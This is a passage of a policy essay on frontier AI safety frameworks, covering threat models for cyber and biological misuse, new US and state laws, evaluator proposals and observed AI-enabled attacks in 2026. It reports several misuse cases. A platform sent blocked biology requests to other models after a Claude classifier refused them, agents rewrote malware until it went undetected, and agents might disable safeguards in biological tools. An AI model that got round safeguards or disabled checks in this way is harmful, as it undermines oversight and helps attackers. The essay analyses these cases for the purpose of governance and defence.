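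The Forum's grants have had more visible results. With its partner, the AI Safety Fund, it has allocated more than $10 million to research. The Forum's *Latest from the FMF* lists some of the results in biology. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test, whose 322 questions, many with original micrographs and photographs, are about solving practical problems in virus research. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats, arranged by the stages an attacker would go through. The Forum and the non-profit Sentinel Bio also paid for a large laboratory study of whether AI helps novices.

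SecureBio's test is available to companies' safety teams, regulators and academics. Companies that use it give their models the same questions, even if they define "meaningful" help differently. Government institutes can have a similar effect. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested models from both Anthropic and OpenAI for hacking ability, and Meserole reports that many developers have voluntary channels to its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. I'd guess that these shared testers have done more to align what companies measure than the Forum's papers have, though nobody appears to have studied this.

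### Law made the frameworks harder to abandon

The laws came too late to explain why the developers first converged. Williams and Freund instead describe company frameworks as a foundation for legislation in Europe, California and New York. All three laws now require large developers to assess catastrophic or systemic risks, but none sets the level of capability at which a model counts as dangerous.

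METR quotes the passages on thresholds from the European code and the Californian law. The New York entry in the table relies on Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*.

| Law | Thresholds and assessment | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with Measure 4.1 of its Code of Practice | For each systemic risk, measurable tiers based on capabilities, including at least one the model hasn't reached | The Act binds providers of general-purpose models; the Code covers those that sign it | Duties have applied since 2025; the European Commission has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026 |
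| California's SB 53 | A published framework describing how the developer sets thresholds for catastrophic capabilities and assesses models against them | Developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework, reviewed at least yearly, that covers risk assessment, safeguards and third-party evaluation | Developers above the same two limits whose models are developed, deployed or operating in New York | Final version signed on 27 March 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

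The European code is the most demanding about thresholds, because a developer whose model has reached every tier has to define a higher one. This may be partly why Anthropic, which signed the code, still grades cyber capabilities in its compliance document after removing them from its voluntary policy. Soares (2026) reports in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed too. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show some other way that it complies with the Act.

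Providers of the most advanced models must address dangers including CBRN incidents and cyber offence (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*, 2026). The European Commission can now evaluate models itself, restrict access to them, and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026). On 29 August 2026, the Commission sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* notes that one set covered safety, security and independent evaluation, but the Commission hasn't named the companies that received it.

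California leaves more to the developer, which decides what its own framework promises. The company must publish its thresholds and comply with that framework, so breaking a promise can become a legal matter. Anthropic supported the bill. In *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, New York's governor called the two states' laws "a unified benchmark", but developers have 15 days to report a serious safety incident in California and 72 hours in New York. New York has opened a registration portal, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new state research centre will help officials review the companies' frameworks. A similar law in Illinois, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027 and adds independent audits.

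The law's influence on company documents is clearest in the thresholds for catastrophic risk. Under the RAISE Act, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than fifty people, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework uses almost the same figures, and they also appear in the federal bills.

New York's definition is also narrower than the companies' agreement on cyber misuse. It covers expert-level help with CBRN weapons, but in cyber it covers attacks that a model conducts without human oversight. It seems to exclude attacks that people carry out themselves with a model's advice, even though helping such people is one of the two cyber dangers the Forum's members say they share.

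### Who would check the companies?

Congress hasn't passed a frontier safety law, and the main dispute is over who should evaluate the developers and what should happen when an evaluator is alarmed.

The FRONTIER Act, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026 by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would create a licensed profession of AI evaluators. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office, the Commerce Department would license private "independent verification organizations", and each of the very largest developers would have to retain one. These evaluators could see unredacted records at any time, and would judge whether, given the developer's safeguards, a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. An evaluator that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce, who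 could suspend the model. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether the evaluators were still independent of the industry.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico revealed on 16 October 2026, is looser. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that developers could pay evaluators as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. The 72-hour deadline is the same, but the department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model. The draft would also override some state laws, including rules on outside evaluation, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

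Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling* quotes Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, who called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act on rulemaking and emergency powers. He preferred its provisions on evaluators' access to information, and noted that a company might have good reason to distrust an administration with the power to shut down its models. Mowshowitz was much harsher, and thought Anthropic was protecting its business at the expense of safety. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company would revise the draft to make clear that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.

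The draft is weaker than what Anthropic had proposed four months earlier. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) warned of "evaluator shopping", in which companies pick the least demanding evaluator. It suggested that government agencies could rate evaluators and randomly assign the best ones to developers, and that a common industry fund could pay them. A register of evaluators whom the developers pay directly does much less to prevent evaluator shopping.

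Other proposals rely more on the government's own testers. In September, senators from both parties discussed letting the Commerce Secretary send government auditors to test companies' products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* describes Senator Maria Cantwell's proposal for government and independent experts to test models continuously, with audits before release. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would go furthest. Developers would have to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy before they could deploy a model, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

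The Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trahan is now reworking the FRONTIER Act to override only weaker state laws, and that Obernolte hasn't agreed to the changes. The original version would have displaced the California, New York and Illinois laws. President Trump suggested in September that existing powers were enough, so he might veto any of these bills if Congress passed them.

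### Is the agreement a good sign?

People who welcome the convergence argue that no company has all the relevant expertise. In its brief on reporting incidents, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) presents information-sharing as a way of "pooling collective knowledge", including knowledge from cybersecurity, where companies have exchanged warnings for much longer. A developer that discovers a new way around its safeguards can warn the others before attackers try it on them. Common practices should also make companies easier to compare. When the Seoul commitments were announced, Ben Garfinkel of the Centre for the Governance of AI expected them to speed up the development of shared standards and help the public judge whether each company was doing enough.

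Comparing results has been difficult because the companies use different baselines. The case for pooling expertise is stronger, since few companies could have built a good virology test alone, and this one came from outside the industry.

Critics worry that companies that write their own standard will choose one they can comfortably meet. Williams and Freund complain that Anthropic is "grading its own homework" because it sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues more broadly that the public relies almost entirely on what developers choose to disclose. The article is from Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and helped to devise the kind of evaluator that the FRONTIER Act would license, so Fathom has an interest in the outcome. But Anthropic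 conceded much the same point in June when it wrote that "self-assessment is not enough".

The evidence that the companies chose convenient standards is mixed. All six Forum members promise to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, which is expensive and makes unwelcome results more likely. A company looking for the easiest standard would have left that promise out, as five of the twelve companies METR reviewed did. But Anthropic has already weakened its most demanding promise, which was to stop.

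I think shared blind spots are the more serious worry. The twelve companies read one another's policies, signed the same commitments and, in six cases, belonged to the same working groups. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the thresholds are sensible than it would be if they had studied the dangers separately. Omissions can also spread this way, as they may have in the cyber frameworks. Most of these have no threshold for help to expert attackers, and most address only one attacker at a time, though these are difficult problems that separate teams might have missed too.

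Legislation could make such omissions permanent. The FRONTIER Act would require developers' frameworks to incorporate widely accepted industry approaches and meet minimum government requirements. If officials based those requirements on current practice, licensed evaluators could end up checking companies against a standard with the same gaps. Government testers are better placed to notice what is missing, provided they design some of their own tests. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's test of Claude Mythos 5 led Anthropic to revise its risk assessment.

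## How is a threat model for cyber or biological misuse built?

Analysts build a threat model by starting with a disaster and working backwards to the points where an AI model could help someone cause it. If they overlook a kind of attack, evaluators probably won't test for it.

### From a disaster to a test

For cyber, the Frontier Model Forum suggests starting with outcomes such as destructive attacks on critical infrastructure, or data breaches that do great economic damage. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) gives unusually open reasons for its choice of threats. Anthropic leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons because a lack of materials limits their makers more than a lack of knowledge does. It puts biology ahead of chemistry because chemical attackers would probably need many smaller attacks to reach a catastrophic scale, which would give the authorities chances to notice.

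Analysts then describe the attackers, including their skills, tools, money and aims. In cyber, attackers range from novices to state-backed groups. Analysts need this description to judge whether a given piece of help matters, because an explanation that helps a novice may contain nothing new for an expert.

The path is the list of steps an attacker must complete. Cyber analysts can describe it in great detail, but published accounts of the biological path are much less detailed. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, names only four stages: ideas, acquisition, design and formulation, and release.

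Analysts look for bottlenecks on that path, then for the ones a model could relieve. There may be fewer of these, since a model can explain a method but can't provide a laboratory or a rare material.

Each bottleneck that a model could relieve needs a test, though the test may measure the relevant ability only indirectly. The Forum suggests that companies might relate a cyber threat model to scores on benchmarks such as SWE-bench Verified, which measures whether a model can fix real faults in software. A high score is evidence that the model can work with unfamiliar code, which is necessary for finding vulnerabilities, but it does not show that the model can break into systems. Writing down the link between the score and the threat at least lets critics examine it. The company can also use it to decide which requests its safeguards should refuse or monitor most closely.

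Finally, analysts revise the threat model when they learn from new threat intelligence, test results, security research or incident reports. Anthropic lists some changes that would make it reconsider its threat model for known chemical and biological weapons. These include changes in how long someone needs access to an AI model before it helps, the number of potential attackers, and the complexity of the path. Listing them in advance would make it harder for the company to ignore such a change later.

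### Where the scenarios come from

Past attacks supply the most solid material for a threat model. The Frontier Model Forum recommends studying NotPetya and the Morris Worm. NotPetya spread from Ukraine to large companies around the world in 2017, and several governments blamed the Russian military for it. One graduate student wrote the Morris Worm, which disrupted much of the early internet in 1988. Studying both is useful partly because analysts who had studied only NotPetya might conclude that only a government can cause great harm. For more recent material, the Forum points to the OWASP Top 10, a list of the most critical security risks in web applications, and to M-Trends, a report that the security company Mandiant bases on the incidents it responds to.

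Developers have much less history to draw on for biological misuse. Anthropic notes that chemical and biological attacks by terrorists have been rare and have caused limited casualties. It uses natural pandemics to judge how bad a successful attack could be, citing an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion. This is a sensible way to estimate the damage, but it doesn't help estimate the probability that anyone could cause it on purpose.

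Expert surveys can fill some of the gaps. For example, experts can estimate how often a given kind of attacker would get through a given step. But averaging their estimates can hide disagreement. Anthropic reports that experts disagree about the importance of tacit knowledge, the practical skill needed to turn theory into results. If half of them think a novice with perfect instructions would almost certainly succeed, and half think the novice would almost certainly fail, the average will be about 50%, an estimate that none of them would give.

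In a workshop, AI researchers and security specialists can work out together how a new AI ability might lead to a new method of attack, which neither group could easily do alone. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through a multi-stage incident that combines AI with ordinary hacking techniques. Someone playing the defender can object that the attack would have set off an alarm two steps earlier. A survey that asks about one step at a time is less likely to turn up that objection.

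For its chemical and biological threat models, Anthropic consulted Deloitte and SecureBio, and drew on an expert workshop that the Forum organised.

### The Cyber Kill Chain, ATT&CK and STRIDE

Cyber analysts can use existing computer security frameworks to map the path of an attack. The Frontier Model Forum names three that AI threat models often include.

The Cyber Kill Chain, from the defence company Lockheed Martin, divides an attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final goal. Because each stage depends on the ones before it, analysts can ask at which stage attacks usually fail.

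ATT&CK, a catalogue maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, adds detail by listing attackers' tactics (their goals, such as stealing passwords) and the techniques they have used for each. Evaluators can compare their tests with the catalogue to see what they have left out. A company might find, for instance, that nearly all its tests are about attacking websites.

STRIDE, developed at Microsoft, starts from the system under attack instead of the attacker. The name is an acronym for six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts ask which of the six could happen in each part of the system, which makes them less likely to forget a whole category.

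None of these frameworks gives the probability that an attacker completes a step. Because ATT&CK records what attackers have already done, it is least helpful with methods that would become practical only with AI.

### A worked example

A larger example than the earlier one, again with invented numbers, shows how a model's help could change the number of successful attacks. Suppose that 1,000 criminal groups each make two attempts a year to shut down a large organisation's network, and that an attempt has four steps:

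- getting into the network (probability 0.5)
- gaining control of the important systems (0.1)
- avoiding detection for long enough (0.4)
- doing damage that the organisation can't quickly repair (0.25)

The groups make 2,000 attempts a year. Each attempt has a 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 0.005, chance of succeeding, so about 10 attacks succeed a year. An AI model could change that number in several ways.

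| What the model changes | Successful attacks a year |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 |
| Raises the 0.1 step to 0.4 | 40 |
| Raises the 0.5 step to 0.9 | 18 |
| Multiplies the probability of every step by 1.5 | 51 |
| Doubles the number of attempts | 20 |

Help with the hardest step again matters most, although the model raises that step's probability by less (0.3) than it raises the probability of getting into the network (0.4). The total grows by the same factor as a step's probability, so even perfect help with a step that attackers already pass half the time could only double the total.

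The last two rows show the risk of looking only at bottlenecks. In this example, a model that gives moderate help at every step does more damage than one that makes the hardest step much easier, yet an evaluator who tested each step separately might find nothing alarming. A model could also double the number of successful attacks without changing any of the probabilities, if it reduced the resources needed for each attempt enough that the groups tried twice as often.

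### Where the multiplication fails

The answer is right only if each probability applies to the attempts that actually reach that step. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 groups are experts who always gain control of the systems and always avoid detection, while the other 900 never gain control. Averaged over all groups, the chance of gaining control is still 0.1, and the chance of avoiding detection could still be 0.4. But only the experts get far enough for detection to matter, so about 25 attacks succeed each year instead of 10. Evaluators could easily make this mistake if they measured each step with a different set of volunteers.

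The calculation also assumes that attackers get one try at each step. If a group can attempt to gain control five times without anyone noticing, and each try is independent, its chance of succeeding at least once rises from 0.1 to about 0.41. Repeated attempts therefore help the group as much as the AI model would have. Bottlenecks limit attackers most when a failed attempt sets the attacker back, for example by alerting the defenders.

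A bottleneck can matter much less when attackers have an alternative route. Suppose that, in the same example, they already have another way to gain control that works 30% of the time. They would use it, and 30 attacks a year would succeed without the AI model. If the model raised the original method's success rate from 10% to 40%, it would add 10 successful attacks a year instead of 30.

Defenders also respond to a run of successful attacks by installing patches and watching their networks more closely, perhaps with help from the same model, so probabilities estimated this year may be wrong next year.

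The four probabilities are guesses, and if each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the true number of successful attacks could be anywhere from fewer than 1 to 160 a year. Comparisons between steps are more reliable than the total, because quadrupling the probability at one step quadruples the total whatever the other probabilities are. The method is therefore more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting how many attacks will happen.

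### How Meta, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do it

Meta publishes each step of its reasoning from outcome to test, and *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reproduces it in full. For each of its three cyber outcomes, Meta describes a scenario and what a model would need to be able to do. One outcome is a fully automated break-in at a well-protected company. In the scenario, the attacker holds the company to ransom or steals its most valuable intellectual property, either quickly or for much less than the same service costs on the black market. Meta links this to the ability to solve complex capture-the-flag challenges reliably at a professional level.

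The black-market price is a good baseline, because a criminal who can't hack can already hire someone who can. Another of Meta's scenarios uses an equally concrete measure, based on software flaws that would take a team of experts at least a month, on average, to find. The link to the capture-the-flag test is weaker, because someone who can solve hard puzzles one at a time may still fail to move through a live network while its owners are watching.

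Google DeepMind uses scenarios more as a way to measure harm. Its thresholds refer to expected harm, so in principle its analysts have to estimate the harm with and without the model. For biology, it considers this harm in a set of reference scenarios. If each successful attack in the worked example did $5 million of damage, a model that eased the bottleneck would add $150 million of damage a year, but calculating this requires all of the uncertain numbers.

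Outsiders can't easily check those numbers for Google DeepMind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) examined twelve companies' policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that only Meta and xAI publish concrete threat scenarios or causal pathways. Readers of Google DeepMind's framework therefore know that reference scenarios exist, but don't know enough about the attackers and targets in them to repeat the analysis.

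Anthropic puts its threat models in its Risk Reports, where it has room to explain them. The February 2026 report covers the threat, the role of AI, the possible damage, the likelihood and the reasons for prioritizing the threat. It has separate models for known and novel chemical and biological weapons.

In the threat model for known weapons, the attackers are individuals or small groups with modest resources, and AI could raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic assumes that the work would take months and that a non-expert would need persistent guidance, with dozens of questions spread over weeks or longer. This assumption affects both its tests and its safeguards. Anthropic worries most about jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) that work across the whole subject without making the answers worse, and less about those that work only briefly. It admits that someone might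 instead get a detailed plan in one session and carry it out alone, in which case it would have less confidence in its safeguards.

The threat model for novel weapons covers better-resourced teams, including ones with expert support. AI would act like a group of world-class specialists. For a catastrophe to occur, somebody would have to mount a well-resourced effort in breach of international agreements, succeed, and then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Anthropic considers each step plausible but the whole sequence highly unlikely. This is the same reasoning as multiplying the probabilities in the worked example, but without numbers.

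Anthropic rated the overall risk from novel weapons as "low", higher than the "very low but not negligible" risk from known ones, although it believes novel weapons are much harder to make. This is probably because novel weapons could do far more damage than COVID-19 and the uncertainty about them is larger. The report lists classifiers, access controls and other protections to prevent help with known weapons, but only continued monitoring of capabilities for novel ones.

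In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for novel weapons "to better track the threat model of concern". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" attackers. The new one, described earlier, covers AI that could stand in for rare specialists. Anthropic has in effect based the threshold on these specialists' expertise, which its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) calls the "primary barrier" to making such weapons.

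In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts that a model replacing specialists is a reasonable main scenario, but he worries about considering only that scenario. His worry has some support in the arithmetic, because a model that helped moderately at every stage, without replacing any specialist, might increase the danger more than one that replaced a specialist at a single stage.

Mowshowitz makes a broader criticism of Anthropic's August 2026 report, which lists eight ways a misaligned model could do harm. He argues that addressing every way on such a list doesn't rule out the ones that aren't on it. He was writing about misalignment, but the same doubt applies to the February report's similar list of ways an attacker could get sustained help with a known weapon.

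In its August report, Anthropic splits misalignment risk into the probability of a problem, the harm that would follow and the share of that harm that safeguards would fail to prevent. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the chemical and biological part of the report as less formalised. Mowshowitz agrees that the misalignment formula is true by definition but doubts that anyone can measure its terms, so a similar formula might add little to the biological threat model.

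### When an AI agent operates biological tools

In most of these threat models, a person asks a chatbot for advice. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published on 31 July 2026 by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, considers what changes when an AI agent does some of the work. An agent is a system that can plan a task and carry it out with other software. Biological tools include AI models trained on biological data, such as genomes, and specialised programs for analysis and design.

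Many of these tools are hard to use because a scientist may need to choose the right one for the problem, prepare the data, write code and interpret the output. That difficulty has been a bottleneck, and an agent could remove it without any advance in biology. The Frontier Model Forum cites RAND research from June 2026 in which agents could already do the initial work of choosing and operating several such tools. The Forum expects agents to coordinate longer sequences of work soon.

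The Forum separates this lowering of barriers from what it calls raising the ceiling of harm, where skilled people use agents and tools to develop something worse than they could have before. Anthropic's two threat models differ in a similar way. Agents affect both the barriers and the ceiling, so a company can't account for them just by adding another scenario about novices.

Besides human experts and non-experts, the Forum considers AI agents that carry out parts of the work with little human involvement. It groups such agents with loss of control, which companies usually treat as a separate risk. An analyst who describes only the human attacker's skill and patience would miss much of what determines whether the attempt succeeds.

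Developers of biological tools sometimes restrict access or leave sensitive data out of training, and some threat models may take this protection for granted. The Forum warns that agents may also weaken it by reproducing part of what the developers withheld. It cites experiments suggesting that safeguards inside a single tool won't be enough, because an agent may ignore or disable them.

Evaluators therefore need to test models and tools together, because each could look acceptable alone while the combination does something neither can do separately. An agent may also help at several stages of the same project, so that moderate improvements multiply, as in the worked example. Monitoring also has to change, because warning signs may be spread across many of the agent's actions instead of appearing in one suspicious question.

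The brief calls its conclusions preliminary and doesn't estimate how much any of this raises the risk. Agents may reduce the practical burden of a project without changing the underlying scientific problem. Some obstacles lie outside the AI system, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers can make on the sequences people order. A good threat model should include these checks, even though AI developers don't control them.

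### Low scores for risk modelling

The harshest published assessment of this work comes from Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management. They scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For risk modelling, Meta scored 41%, xAI 31%, and the other ten between 4% and 29%. No company published probability or severity scores for its risk models.

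Stelling and colleagues also gave every company 10% or less for committing to use red-teaming results in its risk models, even though Anthropic has described outside experts who probed its models and helped define its biological threat models. The scores were low because SaferAI scored only what companies promise in their frameworks, not system cards or research papers. It also scored version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which came before the Risk Reports.

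The companies don't appear to have responded publicly to their scores, but the assessment itself includes many of the objections they could raise. Its benchmark is aspirational, drawn from industries that have had decades to develop their methods. A company's private work may be better than its public commitments. Scoring involves judgement, and a framework can earn marks for having a process even if the process is poor. The organisation behind the assessment also discloses that it helped G42 write its framework, which came third overall.

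These points make the scores a poor guide to how well a company understands its risks, but they don't fully answer the criticism. SaferAI looks only at frameworks because a research paper may describe something a company did once, whereas a framework commits the company to keep doing it. Anthropic's detailed threat models are valuable, but the February report doesn't oblige the company to publish equally detailed ones next time.

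### Would Bayesian networks do better?

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, object that companies treat cyber thresholds as lines that a model has either crossed or not, even though the evidence is about probabilities. They also think the thresholds focus too much on spectacular new attacks and might miss smaller improvements to common attacks that shift the balance between attackers and defenders.

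Jackson and colleagues also criticise comparisons with earlier AI systems, because small increases can add up. They prefer comparisons with what people can do without AI. Their criticism applies more to Meta's and Amazon's baselines, described earlier, than to Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's.

They propose to fix this with a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node stands for something uncertain, such as an attacker's skill, and each arrow shows that one thing affects the probability of another. Analysts fill in the probabilities from test results, incident data and expert opinion, and a computer calculates how likely each outcome is.

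In the invented example with 100 expert groups, arrows would run from the attacker's skill to gaining control and to avoiding detection, and the network would correctly give 25 successful attacks where simple multiplication gave 10. If a new AI model let the other 900 groups gain control 30% of the time, and a third of those attempts avoided detection, analysts would change one probability and the total would rise to about 48.

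Analysts can also use the network to estimate who was behind a successful attack. Before the new model, every successful attack came from an expert group. Afterwards, if an investigator knows only that an attack succeeded, the chance that experts were behind it is about 53%. Analysts can also vary each number in turn to see which one matters most, and so which ability should be tested most carefully.

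Researchers have used these networks to study ship collisions and accidents at chemical plants, which are also rare and serious. Jackson and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Barrett and others that combines them with ATT&CK to model cyber misuse of AI. They illustrate their own proposal with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Phishing is easier to study than a catastrophic attack because it happens constantly and leaves plenty of evidence.

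They acknowledge several difficulties. In practice, the networks often treat each step as either a success or a failure, so they don't capture partial successes. Data on attacks that use AI is scarce, experts disagree, and reports from the security industry may exaggerate threats to increase demand for its products. Modellers also have to keep updating both the network's structure and its numbers. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the results against.

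The Frontier Model Forum sees the same problem of uncertainty in any threshold based on probabilities. This uncertainty is a strong reason not to base a release decision solely on one calculated number, but a weaker reason not to publish rough estimates. A company that calls a risk "low" has already made a rough estimate, and publishing a range would show outsiders how uncertain that estimate is.

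Even an accurate network couldn't determine how much risk is acceptable. In the example, a company could learn from the network that its model would raise the number of successful attacks from 25 to 48, but not whether the model's benefits would justify the 23 additional attacks. Jackson and colleagues think society should decide that, and note that the people most exposed to such attacks usually have little say.

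## Does observed misuse match the threat models?

In cyber, the threat models match only part of the observed misuse. Since September 2026, attackers have mostly used AI to carry out familiar attacks faster and against more targets, while most of the developers' thresholds describe a single attacker who gains a new ability. In biology, there is much less evidence to compare. The misuse Anthropic has made public involved trained scientists, and none of it shows that anyone used a model to make a weapon.

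### Familiar attacks, and many more of them

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the attackers were using "agentic offensive frameworks", software that security professionals built to test their clients' defences. An operator sets a goal, and an AI model splits it into steps, runs hacking tools, reads the results and chooses what to do next. The NCSC found that these frameworks work faster than people, search more thoroughly and cost little to run. But they exploit old weaknesses, and ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency has seen.

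The NCSC had predicted much of this in May 2025, when it forecast that AI tools would increase the volume of attacks on unpatched systems. In the same forecast, quoted in ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*, the agency expected AI to improve existing methods "rather than creating novel threat vectors".

It is hard to tell how big the rise is. The NCSC received 1,831 reports of cyberattacks in its last reporting year, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, but that year ended on 31 August, just before the rise began. Japan's figures are more useful. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026) reported that the privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, roughly eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200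 a month. AI probably played a part in many of these breaches, but the regulator's total doesn't separate them from the rest, and one break-in at a supplier could lead several of its customers to file reports.

The American warnings contain even fewer numbers. On 5 December the FBI announced that hackers had been using AI against government, law enforcement and other critical sectors since at least October. It didn't name the victims or the culprits, as Skinner (2026) notes in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*. The FBI calls the technology "super intelligence" because an executive order requires the term, so the phrase isn't a judgement of the models' capability. That week the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported "numerous incidents" in the United States. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack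 Government* (2026) notes that CISA gave no count and didn't separate attempted break-ins from successful ones. Like the NCSC, CISA thinks the frameworks have changed the tempo of attacks but not the techniques.

### Attempts and break-ins

An attack can target far more systems than it compromises. In October a group that Microsoft links to the Chinese state used ARTEX, a free framework released in July, to attack customers of the software company ConnectWise. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) says the attack "enabled access" to more than 2,250 customers' cloud systems. But Microsoft's figure, as The Hacker News reports it, was for attempted sign-ins. The security company Huntress identified at least 162 compromised systems, according to iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide*. That is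 about a fourteenth of the FBI's number, though Huntress may not have found them all.

Another Chinese group, Vapor Panda, used ARTEX against more than 200 organisations and planted malware at nine, a success rate below 5%. An attacker who carefully chose ten targets and broke into three would have had a higher success rate but fewer victims. As in the earlier worked example, more attempts can mean more victims even when no single step gets easier.

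Some criminals now seem to have more victims than they can handle. TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'* describes a Reuters report in which an American company tried to give in to its attackers' demands, but the hackers told it to wait until they had capacity. This is one anecdote, but it suggests that some gangs are now limited more by their capacity to collect money than by their ability to break in. A threat model that stops at the break-in would leave out this change and the extra damage if AI took over the negotiations.

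In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, in the largest theft of the autumn and the hardest to classify. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (November 2026). According to Binance's investigation, which Futurism covered that month, the preparation took months and included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (November 2026) that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. If he is right, the theft is weak evidence that AI makes attackers more capable, and better evidence that companies give attackers new ways in when they connect AI tools to valuable systems. Capability thresholds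 don't cover that danger, because they concern what a model can do for an attacker.

### Inside the attackers' accounts

Government agencies mostly see what happened to the victims, while developers can sometimes see what the attackers asked for. Several developers publish threat intelligence reports about the misuse they find. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they can't show what typical misuse looks like. All the cyber cases involved its Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos.

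Anthropic concludes that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". Its best example is a lone French-speaking hacktivist who targeted 42 organisations, many of them connected with European politics, and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist ran the campaign for a month on stolen API keys (the credentials that let a program use a paid AI service). One person plainly did the work of a team. But Anthropic doesn't establish how skilled this person was beforehand or what they could have done without Claude, so the case is stronger evidence that AI increases the scale of attacks than that it lets novices carry out sophisticated ones.

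A Chinese-speaking group's activity is a closer match, fitting Amazon's published threshold for moderately skilled attackers almost exactly. Two of its members were undergraduates studying computing, and one had been an intern at a security company. They set up AI agents to search security products for unknown flaws around the clock, and one of these workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. But Amazon's threshold applies only to its own models. The students were using Claude, and Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers cyber.

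The students' work also complicates Anthropic's claim that none of the operations depended on an entirely novel technique. The claim fairly describes most of the autumn's attacks, but it is less reassuring about the students' research. Their method of attack may be old, but installing every available fix does not protect against a zero-day.

Other users were already experts. Anthropic describes a Russian espionage operation that targeted more than 20 organisations, and links it to the group known as Midnight Blizzard. The operation's AI agents checked whether security products could detect its malware and, if so, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. Defenders normally slow such groups down by publishing ways to recognise their tools, which forces the groups to rebuild them. This sets attackers back much less when the rebuilding is automatic.

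In nearly all these cases, people still chose the targets, reviewed what they had stolen and decided how to profit from it. Anthropic notes that in several of the most serious break-ins, a person directed every step. Full automation, which Meta and OpenAI include in their thresholds, is therefore a better indicator of how many attacks one person can run than of how bad each will be.

### Scientists, not novices

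Anthropic's report also contains five biological cases. The company believes it is the first to publish evidence of possible misuse of this kind on its own platform. It withheld the names of the institutions and countries, and the table also omits the biological agents.

| Who | What they wanted | Which model | How far they got |
|---|---|---|---|
| A platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions | A funding application for work that could make a virus more dangerous | A Claude classifier blocked the requests; the platform later sent such requests to other companies' models | The research apparently went beyond a proposal, and Claude later helped edit the write-ups |
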